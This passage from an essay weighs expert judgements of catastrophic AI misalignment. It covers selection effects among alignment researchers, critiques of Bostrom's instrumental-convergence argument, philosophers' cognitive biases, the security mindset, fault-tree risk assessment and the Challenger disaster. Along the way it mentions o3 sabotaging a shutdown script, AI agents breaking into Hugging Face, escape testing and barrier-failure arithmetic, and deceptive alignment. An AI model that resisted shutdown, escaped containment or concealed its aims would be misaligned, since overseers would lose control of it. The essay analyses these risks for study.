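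Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the AI risk specialists they chose may be less well calibrated than people with a forecasting record. They also note that experts who nominate themselves may be more worried than experts in general, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. Where the team could track invitations, 20% of those invited took part. Only nine participants said they worked at leading AI companies, so the panel had little access to private test results.

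The concern about specialists seems justified, because the panel gave high figures for nearly everything. People who claimed expertise in AI's environmental harm gave it a 12% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, which is higher than the misalignment specialists' figure for misalignment. None of the 24 risks, which include exposure to toxic content, fell below 5%. It is more likely that people who specialise in a risk tend to rate it as severe, at least when they have to spread 100 points over a five-step scale that ends in "catastrophic", than that AI is about to cause catastrophes of many kinds. Some of the risks may well deserve their ratings.

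### How selection can imitate learning

People who already think AI is dangerous have more reason to make a career of preventing the danger, so the opinions of alignment researchers can reflect who joined the field rather than what they learned in it. This selection effect is easy to underestimate.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100 of 1,000 students (10%) start with a high credence in catastrophic misalignment, and 20% of them enter the field, compared with 1% of the other 900. The field then has 20 worried members and 9 others, so 69% of its members hold a high credence even though studying alignment changed nobody's mind.

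Learning could produce the same share of worried researchers. If worry had no influence on who entered the field, about 3 of the 29 recruits would be worried at first. If 17 of the other 26 then became worried through their studies, 20 of the 29 would again be worried, and a survey would find 69% in both cases.

The selection effect has a simple formula:

odds of a high credence in the field = odds among students × (entry rate of the worried ÷ entry rate of the rest)

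In the example, the odds of worried to unworried members are 1:9 multiplied by 20, or 20:9. The ratio of entry rates multiplies the odds just as the strength of evidence does when someone updates a credence. An outsider who mistakes selection for learning therefore treats the field's opinion as though its members had found evidence favouring the danger by 20 to 1. Departures can add to the effect. If six of the nine unworried members and two of the 20 worried ones left, the worried share would rise to 86%.

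Philosophers of religion are a real example of a similar pattern. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reported a 2009 survey of professional philosophers. About 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, and 19% towards atheism. Among all the philosophers, about 15% accepted or leaned towards theism, and 73% towards atheism. By the formula, selection alone would explain the gap if theists were about 19 times as likely as atheists to specialise in the subject. That is believable, because religious people have an obvious reason to study it. The ratio is rough because there were fewer than 50 specialists.

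Most philosophers of religion believe in God, but few atheist philosophers treat this as a strong reason to believe. If they are right to discount that majority, an outsider should also discount the majority view among alignment researchers, unless the two cases differ in a relevant way.

One possible difference is how people form their opinions. Many theists acquire their belief in childhood, before they encounter philosophical arguments for it. Hardly anyone grows up believing in misaligned AI, so a student who is worried on entering the field has usually read the arguments and found them convincing. The student's opinion is therefore some evidence for the arguments. But the relevant proportion is 100 students out of 1,000, not 20 researchers out of 29, because the useful figure would be the share of people persuaded among all who study the arguments carefully, whatever they do afterwards.

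Alignment researchers also have experiments, which philosophers of religion mostly lack. An outsider can take the results seriously without taking the field's average credence seriously, because anyone counting the runs in which o3 sabotaged a script would have found the same 79. Selection could still affect which experiments researchers run.

### Evidence that would separate the two

The best evidence would come from asking people how likely they think catastrophic misalignment is, once when they enter the field and again some years later. Nobody seems to have published such a study. It would not be expensive, because many researchers enter through fellowships, whose organisers could survey every applicant. Rejected applicants would make a useful comparison group, since they had the same interest in the subject but less chance to study it full-time.

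Researchers do revise their opinions, and not always towards alarm. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked about the scenario made famous by Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Of their respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate of its probability since their first year in the field. They may, however, have become more worried about other scenarios rather than less worried overall.

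Bensinger's survey also supports this. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss from failing to solve the technical problems above 10%. In 2021, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations who answered a similar question (58%) did so. He thought opinion had probably shifted since his prediction, though his original guess may have been too high.

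Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in the other direction. Both had built neural networks for decades before they became publicly alarmed in 2023, so worry about misalignment can't explain why they entered AI. They are good examples of researchers learning, or at least responding to new systems. But they are famous partly because they changed their minds, and nobody has counted the eminent researchers who, like LeCun, looked at the same systems and stayed calm.

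The superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament were outsiders who studied the arguments. After months of debate, their median estimate was still far below the domain experts', and the domain experts had hardly changed their estimates either. These results count equally against the idea that anyone who looks carefully will become worried and the idea that the worry fades under scrutiny.

The tournament's expert group also had a selection problem. About 42% of the domain experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider AI one of the world's most serious problems.

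Evidence is thinnest about people who left the field. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made the news because he thought that AI might kill everyone. A researcher who decides that the danger is exaggerated and goes to work on medical imaging is unlikely to make the news, and surveys sent through organisations will miss that person. Bensinger did include people who had recently left OpenAI, but they may not have left the field.

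### Is the field insular?

Selection determines who enters a field, and a closed community can then keep its members from changing their minds. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, identify four channels through which the field develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Advisers who steer worried students towards the field raise the ratio of entry rates, which makes the ratio of 20 in the worked example easier to believe.

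*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same study to describe a close-knit community that has its own jargon, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and has a large influence on policy for its size. It warns of monoculture and recommends that researchers publish their materials and document their tests so that outsiders can challenge their claims. This would help with experiments, but less with probability estimates, which researchers usually give without showing reasoning that outsiders could check.

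Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* blames the field's insularity on its separation from universities. Researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and avoided academia's problems, but they may also have lost some of its strengths, plausibly including criticism from reviewers who don't share the field's assumptions.

Data on collaboration offer some support for this. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, compared with about 50% if two groups of similar size mixed at random. The links between the communities were also fragile, since 5% of papers accounted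 for more than 85% of them.

The study shows that safety researchers seldom write papers with ethics researchers, but it doesn't show that they seldom meet sceptics. Its keyword-based definition of safety is broad, and its sample leaves out work that appeared only as preprints, where a lot of alignment research is published. The ethics researchers were also insular, with 68.2% of their collaborations among themselves, compared with 73.5% for the safety researchers.

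Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger accusation in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describing AI safety as an echo chamber in which a high P(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment. They offer no data for this, and the wide range of answers in the 2021 surveys is evidence against strict pressure to conform. Colleagues could still exert a milder pressure by treating 5% and 50% as respectable but 0.01% as a sign that someone hasn't understood the problem.

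In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere applies the idea of selection to arguments instead of people. Those who believe in the danger look for arguments that support it and spread the best ones, while those who don't mostly work on something else. A newcomer can then read everything available, judge it fairly and still end up too worried, because some counterarguments were never written. This seriously weakens the idea that a student's conversion is evidence, since students judge the arguments they find.

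For years, nearly everyone paid to think about AI misalignment was on the worried side. The field has done something to correct for this. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, one of its main funders, held a contest for essays on AI risk, and David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* won a prize. The community is therefore not completely closed to arguments against its central worry. But the judges came from the same community, and one contest doesn't make up for years of imbalance.

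Defenders of the field can also point out that every discipline selects its members. People who think climate change matters are more likely to become climate scientists, and nobody concludes that the planet isn't warming. This is a fair reply to the claim that selection shows the field is wrong. But temperature records and tested physical models support climate scientists' conclusions, so nobody has to rely on their average opinion. Alignment researchers have evidence of that kind for some claims about present models, but not for their probabilities of catastrophe.

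A better reply is that selection affects sceptics too. Some worried people who would otherwise have stayed outside the field have become alignment researchers, so the remaining outsiders are less worried on average. In the worked example this effect is small because the field is small. After 29 students join it, 80 of the remaining 971 hold a high credence, or about 8% instead of 10%.

The more important selection effect among sceptics is in who examines the arguments at all. Someone who finds the idea of an AI takeover ridiculous won't spend a month reading about it, so most people with very low estimates have never tested them against the arguments. Their opinions avoid the alignment field's selection effect but aren't informed by what the field has learned. An outsider who wants to correct for selection should therefore give extra weight to people who studied the arguments closely and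 had no prior reason to find them convincing. There are few such people on either side.

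## Philosophers

Some philosophers have closely studied the arguments about misaligned AI with no prior reason to find them convincing. Their job is to examine arguments, and they can usually publish a year's work on these whether or not they find them sound. Most work from public evidence alone, so they can contribute only better judgement of it.

### Reasoning about systems nobody has built

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt contrasts two approaches to AI risk, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy, in *More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 series of posts. People who take the Engineering approach look at how present systems fail and ask which failures will get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach think about extremely capable systems and are willing to use thought experiments about machines that nobody knows how to build.

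Steinhardt, who entered machine learning in 2011, thinks most of his colleagues underrate philosophy. He argues from the engineering record. Making systems larger has repeatedly given them abilities that nobody designed, so he thinks we should expect future systems to fail in ways that present ones don't, perhaps too suddenly for developers to wait and see. People usually picture future AI by starting from existing systems or from humans. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt adds thought experiments as a third starting point, though he thinks all three have weaknesses. He also thinks philosophers underrate data, and he is not satisfied with either the engineering or the philosophical approach.

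One reader of *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a post in the series, pointed out that all its evidence for sudden change came from engineering, and asked whether philosophical reasoning had ever predicted better. Steinhardt replied that the two approaches have different strengths. He thought the usual mix in machine learning was about 95% empirical and 5% philosophical, and he preferred a mix closer to half and half. His preference is a hunch, since nobody has scored the approaches against each other. The best evidence for the philosophical approach is probably alignment theorists' early predictions of reward hacking and resistance to shutdown.

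Another reader of *More Is Different for AI* asked what philosophy could offer besides thought experiments. One answer is clearer concepts. The researcher Ben Garfinkel complains that the classic arguments for AI catastrophe often rely on fuzzy ideas such as "general intelligence" and "goals", according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

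"Goal" can mean the reward that developers set, the result a system produced during training, or an outcome it would keep steering towards in unfamiliar circumstances. These can differ, as they did for the game-playing agent that ran past its coin. An argument that a system will resist shutdown depends on the system having a goal in the last sense, which evidence of a goal in either of the other senses doesn't establish.

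### Does almost any goal lead to power?

The argument that power helps with almost any goal, which Carlsmith relies on, is the best-known case of philosophical reasoning about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence* (2014) has roughly these steps:

1. A highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal.
2. Whatever the goal, the system would be more likely to achieve it if it survived, kept the same goal, and had more intelligence, better technology and more resources.
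3. So a highly intelligent system will probably pursue those things.
4. Humans could switch the system off or change its goal, and they use resources that it could use.
5. So unless its designers choose its goal very carefully, the system will probably destroy or permanently disempower humanity.

Even a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to acquire more computers and remove anyone who might interfere. Bostrom calls much of this speculative, but suggests that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome".

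In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow first objects to the move from step 2 to step 3. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because it would take years and they would probably fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on the time it takes, the chance of success and the alternatives. Gallow thinks people often blur the difference between having resources and trying to get them when they say an AI system "will be incentivised" to get resources. If the system's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk quickly, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

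He then tests step 3 directly. He imagines Sia, a perfectly rational superintelligent agent, and gives each possible world W (each way that things could turn out) a number D(W), which is higher the better that world satisfies Sia's desires. Sia chooses the act A with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of A = the sum, over all worlds, of D(W) × the probability of W if Sia does A

Gallow draws the number for each world at random, independently of the others, from a distribution that is symmetric around an average shared by all worlds. Any desires that favour A over B therefore have an equally probable mirror image that favours B over A. So if Sia only has to choose whether to gather resources, the chance that it gathers them is 50%.

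When Sia has three or more options, she is more likely to choose some than others. If the utilities of outcomes follow a bell curve, our uncertainty about an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. That square root is 1 for an act certain to produce one world, and 0.5 for an act that could produce any of four worlds with equal probability. The more predictable act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. But eliminating humanity isn't obviously a predictable act, since the result could depend on how humans respond.

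Gallow finds two other biases when Sia makes a series of choices, one of which is towards keeping options open. Suppose Sia knows that ten prizes will appear one at a time, and it can have only one. It takes the first only if it wants that one most, so there is a 90% chance that it waits. This bias need not lead Sia to seek power or survival. If Sia can either accept a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice each time it survives, most of its possible plans involve playing at least once.

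The other bias is towards keeping its present desires, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia will later choose between two outcomes, a and b, and could first change its desires so that it would certainly choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of two worlds it now prefers, and if it changes them, it gets a third world, in which its desires have changed and it chooses a. If the values Sia now places on these three worlds come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three. This gives some support to the worry about shutdown, since such a system might resist people who wanted to switch it off and change its desires.

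Gallow warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. He concludes that the biases he found give Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weak support, if any.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument relies on an unstated account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor its main rival supports Bostrom's argument. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) criticise the case for goal preservation, the item that Gallow found most plausible. They argue that rationality alone doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals,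 because an agent that abandons a goal hasn't failed to pursue any goal it still has.

### The reply, and what changed

Bostrom's defenders can reply that no useful system would have Sia's desires. Someone who wants as many paperclips as possible values a world with 101 paperclips slightly more than a world with 100. Gallow's random draw makes the values of those worlds independent, so it almost never produces such a pattern. Companies train systems for goals such as increasing profits, which money and computing power nearly always help achieve.

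This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. Gallow chose random desires because Bostrom's first step was supposed to show that we can learn nothing about a system's goals from its intelligence alone. Anyone who assumes open-ended goals like maximising profit is predicting what training will produce. A company might instead get a system that only wants the milk delivered. Gallow grants that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something random, and that it might not have desires at all.

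A commenter in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that developers will probably build systems that want to preserve themselves. Nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems without such preferences, the commenter says, and current systems already seem to have them to a small degree. If this is right, it hardly matters whether rationality requires self-preservation.

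When Gallow discussed an early draft online, someone objected by describing a decision in which most of the available plans involved gaining power. Gallow replied that such plans were more likely to be chosen because there were more of them, but less likely because their results were harder to predict. He said he had "no idea" which effect would be larger.

The exchange didn't settle whether advanced systems will seek power, but it changed what people should argue about. Bostrom's argument seemed to show, from the nature of rational choice, that nearly any superintelligence would be dangerous. It now looks as though most of the danger has to come from the particular goals that training instils, which researchers can investigate. Gallow wrote the draft as a fellow of the Center for AI Safety, which warns about extinction from AI, so at least some people worried about that risk were willing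 to fund criticism.

### From an argument to a number

Suppose a reader thinks that if Bostrom's argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and really do support its conclusion, the probability of catastrophe is 50%. If it isn't sound, the reader puts the probability at 2%, to cover other ways that AI systems could end up with dangerous aims. If s is the reader's credence that the argument is sound, the overall credence is:

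s × 50% + (1 − s) × 2%

Before reading Gallow, the reader has 40% credence that the argument is sound, which gives a 21% probability of catastrophic misalignment. Afterwards the reader lowers that credence to 10%, which gives 7%. The philosophy paper cuts the estimate by two-thirds without giving the reader any new information about AI systems.

But the 50% and the 2% don't come from Gallow's paper. The 50% depends on things like how well humans could resist a system that sought power, and the 2% depends on how many other routes to catastrophe there are. If the reader had started with 20% instead of 50%, the same change of mind would have mattered much less.

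| Credence that the argument is sound | Overall, if a sound argument supports 50% | Overall, if it supports 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21% | 9% |
| 10% | 7% | 4% |

The reader also had to decide how much to lower their confidence that the argument is sound. Gallow's proofs show what follows if desires are random, but not how much weight to give an argument whose defenders can replace that assumption with another. Deciding that takes judgement, and philosophers' judgement isn't obviously better than anyone else's.

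### Are philosophers better judges?

Philosophers often test a theory by asking what seems true of an imaginary case. In the 2000s, experiments found that irrelevant details influenced ordinary people's judgments about such cases. Many philosophers answered with the "expertise defence", arguing that the participants were mostly undergraduates and that trained philosophers would do better.

Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, reviewed the psychology of expertise to see whether it is reasonable to assume that philosophers' intuitions are more reliable than other people's. Philosophers get little of the feedback that builds skill in fields such as chess and livestock judging. The review also found no good reason to think that philosophers gain an advantage in other ways, such as through practice with hypothetical cases. Weinberg and colleagues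 didn't test any philosophers, though, and a later reply, *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status of Philosophical Expertise*, disputes how much their review can show.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested philosophers and other people on moral cases, some of which involved a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one, you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it by pushing a man into its path. People who read about pushing first were more likely to rate the two acts as equally bad, and this order effect was about as large among philosophers as among other people.

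The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of philosophers who read about the switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read about pushing first. When the order of a second pair of cases reinforced the effect, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel suspects that many philosophers reached a verdict for reasons they were unaware of and then chose a principle to justify it.

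In a larger study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. To encourage reflection, they told half of each group to consider other descriptions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

One question was about a disease expected to kill 800 people. Some participants chose between a programme that would save 200 and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes described by how many people would die. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, compared with 32% when it was about lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

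The delay roughly doubled the time people spent on the boxcar cases, but it didn't reduce either bias. Neither did familiarity with the cases or expertise in the issues they raised. Unlike in 2012, the order of the cases didn't affect philosophers' endorsement of double effect (59% and 62%). Schwitzgebel and Cushman had too few participants in conditions like those of the first study to explain the difference.

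The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the wording effect might be rational, because people may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then affect answers to the second case people read in the same way, but those answers moved towards the ones given for the opposite wording.

Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a preregistered experiment on five kinds of framing, had results slightly more favorable to philosophers. Irrelevant wording influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople overall. The effect was smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a case about a shark, whether an act was described as saving five swimmers or killing a fisherman affected only laypeople's judgments. That result would not have been statistically significant with a correction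 for testing five effects.

Philosophers can still claim to be skilled with arguments, which is different from having reliable reactions to cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study by Jonathan Livengood and colleagues, in which philosophers did better than others on maths problems with tempting wrong answers. They also cite Deanna Kuhn's finding that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than groups such as schoolteachers. Some of this advantage is probably selection, because people who are good at arguing are more likely to study philosophy. But philosophers do get feedback on arguments, since a colleague can point to the line of a proof that contains a mistake.

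Their skill with words is mixed too. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes research in which philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at ignoring associations that didn't fit the context, but just as prone to a bias that this skill should have prevented. This is a concern with words like "goal" and "desire", because it is easy to define them carefully for machines and still have humans in mind.

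An outsider should therefore trust philosophers more to find the step where an argument fails than to estimate the probability of catastrophe. The experiments on philosophers mostly tested moral verdicts, so they don't directly show how well philosophers estimate probabilities. But a similar experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could have some philosophers read about Bostrom's pi-calculating machine and then present-day chatbots, and others read about them in the opposite order, then ask everyone how likely an AI catastrophe is.

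## Security specialists and safety engineers

Security specialists and safety engineers try to find the point where a design fails before anyone gets hurt, so both have practice at reasoning about events that haven't happened. Security specialists assume that an intelligent opponent is trying to cause the failure, while safety engineers mostly assume it would happen by chance.

### Thinking like an attacker

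In *The Security Mindset*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) recalls hearing about SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables so that police can trace a stolen item to its owner. His first idea was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and call the police. He thinks this way of thinking is unnatural even for engineers, whose job is to work out how to make things work.

In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier also distinguishes "Murphy's computer", which has to survive random errors, from "Satan's computer", which has to survive someone who wants it to fail in the worst way at the worst time. If only one input in a billion breaks a program, random errors will probably never produce that input, but an attacker will look for it.

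Yudkowsky thinks AI developers need the same habit. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, he divides it into two parts. The easier part, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking them, and people who have only this part overestimate their safety. The harder part is designing a system whose security depends on few assumptions. A website that stores its users' passwords has to assume that no thief will ever read them. If it stores only scrambled versions, which a thief can't practically turn back into passwords, it depends much less on that assumption. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, suggests that the harder part matters most when a system is so new that its builders have to invent their own good practices.

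Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares AI developers to security specialists. Security specialists defend against people who will search for any flaw, and AI developers may have to deal with systems smarter than they are that find unforeseen ways to pursue their objectives.

The comparison is a good one if a hostile system already exists, because it could study the defences around it and wait for an opening. It is weaker for judging whether training will produce such a system, which is much of Carlsmith's claim 3. Training does find loopholes, as the boat in the lagoon showed, but no opponent changes tactics when developers close one. Training therefore falls somewhere between accidental failure and deliberate attack. Assuming the system is hostile is a sensible rule for designing a container, but it doesn't help estimate how likely the system is to be hostile.

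### What containment can tell us

Security knowledge is much more useful on claim 5, about whether humans would fail to regain control, and on the part of claim 4 that depends on systems escaping. The possible attacker here is the AI system itself, since people who use AI as a weapon are a separate danger.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI rebuilt the systems in which it trains its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation that teams of the company's strongest models try to escape. OpenAI says it learned from the break-in not to rely on sandboxing (running a program in a closed environment) alone, so it also monitors what models do.

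Escape attempts quickly succeed or fail, so these tests give security specialists the feedback they need to become experts on whether a particular barrier holds against present systems. But a failed attempt shows only that those attackers didn't find a way through in the time they had. The systems in Carlsmith's claim 5 may be much more capable than the ones doing the testing, and they may already be running on customers' computers, where the developer has fewer barriers.

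Looking for flaws is also different from estimating how often anyone will exploit them. A skilled burglar can open most front doors, but most houses go unburgled in a given year because few skilled burglars are trying. A specialist who finds a flaw in every design may infer that a design will fail from the fact that it could. That inference is easier to defend for a hostile AI system, which by assumption would be trying to exploit the flaws, possibly in thousands of copies.

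Certainty about containment would settle only part of the question. Carlsmith gives claim 5 a credence of 40%. If a security specialist convinced him that humans were certain to fail, his overall estimate would rise from about 5% to about 13%. If she convinced him that the chance of failure was only 4%, it would fall to about 0.5%. Both changes are large, but reaching Yampolskiy's 99% would also require higher credences in the earlier claims.

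### Adding up small failures

Safety engineers often use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident that nobody has seen. The method became prominent during the Apollo programme, and the nuclear and chemical industries later adopted it, according to Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. To build a fault tree, one of the method's main tools, engineers start from the accident, work backwards to the events that could cause it, and find a failure rate for each part. If several independent events must all happen, they multiply the probabilities. If any one of several rare events is enough, they add the probabilities, which is nearly exact.

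Suppose that a reactor loses its cooling if its main pipe bursts or if it loses all electrical power. It has a grid connection and two backup generators.

| Event | Where the figure comes from | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The grid connection fails during the year | Past records | 10% |
| Both generators then fail to start | 5% × 5%, from tests of each generator | 0.25% |
| The reactor loses all power | 10% × 0.25% | 0.025% |
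| The main pipe bursts during the year | Past records of similar pipes | 0.01% |
| The reactor loses its cooling | 0.025% + 0.01% | 0.035% |

The engineers can calculate the probability, about 1 in 2,900 a year, without ever having seen a reactor lose its cooling. Aviation standards rely on similar reasoning when they require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a rate no manufacturer could demonstrate with test flights.

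The calculation is wrong if the parts don't fail independently. If there is a 1% chance that a single cause, such as contaminated fuel, stops both generators, the probability of losing cooling rises to about 0.135%, nearly four times the first answer, although each generator is almost as reliable as before. The total also leaves out any cause that nobody thought to put in the tree, however likely it is.

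An intelligent opponent is the worst kind of shared cause of failure, because it would look for a weakness that all the barriers have in common. Persistence would be a problem even if the barriers were independent. Three independent barriers that each stop 99% of escape attempts would together let through one in a million, so a system that made 10,000 attempts a day would have about a 1% chance of escaping each day.

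### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and NASA managers gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that if the chance were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

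Some of the engineers' pessimism came from past failure rates. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that with special care NASA might do better than 1 in 100 but probably not reach 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

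The Shuttle's record couldn't settle the argument. It had flown 24 times before Challenger without a loss, which is only about 1.3 times as probable on the managers' figure as on the engineers'. The parts gave better evidence. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Officials were reassured because the erosion was only a third as deep as it would have to be for a seal to fail, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge hasn't fallen, but its designers expected no cracks, so it has no safety factor. An AI company that took comfort from having contained an escape would be open to a similar objection.

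The shuttle programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, or about 1 in 68. If each flight carried the same independent risk, that record is about 260,000 times more probable on the engineers' figure than on the managers'. This comparison gives the engineers an advantage, because Feynman collected opinions after Challenger and hindsight may have influenced some of them. The record of the 110 later flights, with one loss, is still more than 300 times more probable on the engineers' figure.

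The engineers' success was partly luck, though. In 2003 a piece of foam from the external fuel tank struck Columbia's wing, and the damaged shuttle broke up on its return. Feynman had looked closely at only the boosters, the main engines and the avionics, so a fault tree based on his inspections would have left out this accident. He had noted that nobody had made a similar study of the tank or of the orbiter, the part that carries the crew.

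Engineers also disagreed with one another. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a failure on a given mission. No main-engine failure ever destroyed a Shuttle. For each estimate, the last column gives the probability of that record if the estimate had been the chance of losing the vehicle on each mission.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission | Chance of no such loss in 135 flights |
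|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 7% to 26% |

The most pessimistic engineer gave the least accurate estimate on this question, although it may have been more accurate when he made it, because NASA kept improving the engines. The outcome gives little basis for ranking the other three estimates. People remember the Shuttle story because the worried engineers turned out to be right, and presidential commissions rarely investigate warnings that aren't followed by a disaster.

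### Who are the engineers now?

The Shuttle case is good evidence that people can estimate the risk of a system's failure without having watched many such systems fail. But the engineers' advantage over the managers came from things that AI researchers mostly lack, including data from thousands of earlier rocket flights and well-understood physics. The case is therefore weaker evidence that worried AI researchers estimate risk better than AI companies' executives do.

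Feynman describes the usual way to build an aircraft engine, in which engineers study the materials, test components such as bearings one at a time, and only then assemble the whole. The Space Shuttle's main engine was instead designed and put together all at once, so its faults were expensive to trace and difficult to fix. AI developers are in a worse position than the Shuttle's engine builders. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that engineers can't break modern neural networks down into components with known failure rates, despite researchers' efforts to understand how the networks work inside.

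Feynman used one method that needed little theory. The space shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that at least one more surprise was likely in the next 250,000 seconds, the equivalent of 500 missions for one engine, so he would not put the chance of mission failure from unknown flaws below 1 in 500. AI developers could count surprises in the same way. But a count of AI incidents, unlike one of engine faults or asteroid impacts, is a poor guide to what comes next, because developers can't assume, as Feynman could, that the future will be much like the past.

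### Numbers for a system without parts

Wisakanto and colleagues try to keep the method usable by making it less strict. They compare assessing the risks of modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. In their version, assessors trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm in society, place the likelihood and severity of each path in a broad band, such as a power of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

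The 5% in the reactor example comes from counting generators that didn't start. No comparable count exists for loss of control, so the probabilities come from the assessors' judgement, informed by tests where they exist. Errors multiply along a chain of events, as in Carlsmith's table, so three steps with tenfold bands give a thousandfold range. The main benefit of splitting the estimate into steps is that a critic can see which judgement to dispute.

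Other safety researchers doubt that the traditional tools suit AI. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), those tools have worked best where engineers can trace failures to broken parts, behaviour is mostly predictable and people have programmed the objectives explicitly. AI systems may violate many of these conditions, and harm can follow even when every component works as designed. The paper favours system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask which actions by a person or machine controlling a process would be dangerous, and how each might come about. They can then list the scenarios to prevent without estimating the probability of any of them.

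So not all safety engineers accept numerical probabilities for novel systems, and those who do mean something much rougher than a reactor's failure rate. Avoiding numbers also has dangers. NASA's officials preferred "engineering judgment" to "numerical probability usage", yet they still claimed a failure risk of 1 in 100,000.

Another way to deal with the problem is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years, and AI safety researchers have borrowed the idea. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, find significant limitations in the AI versions. They work through a case about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well to conceal other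 aims.

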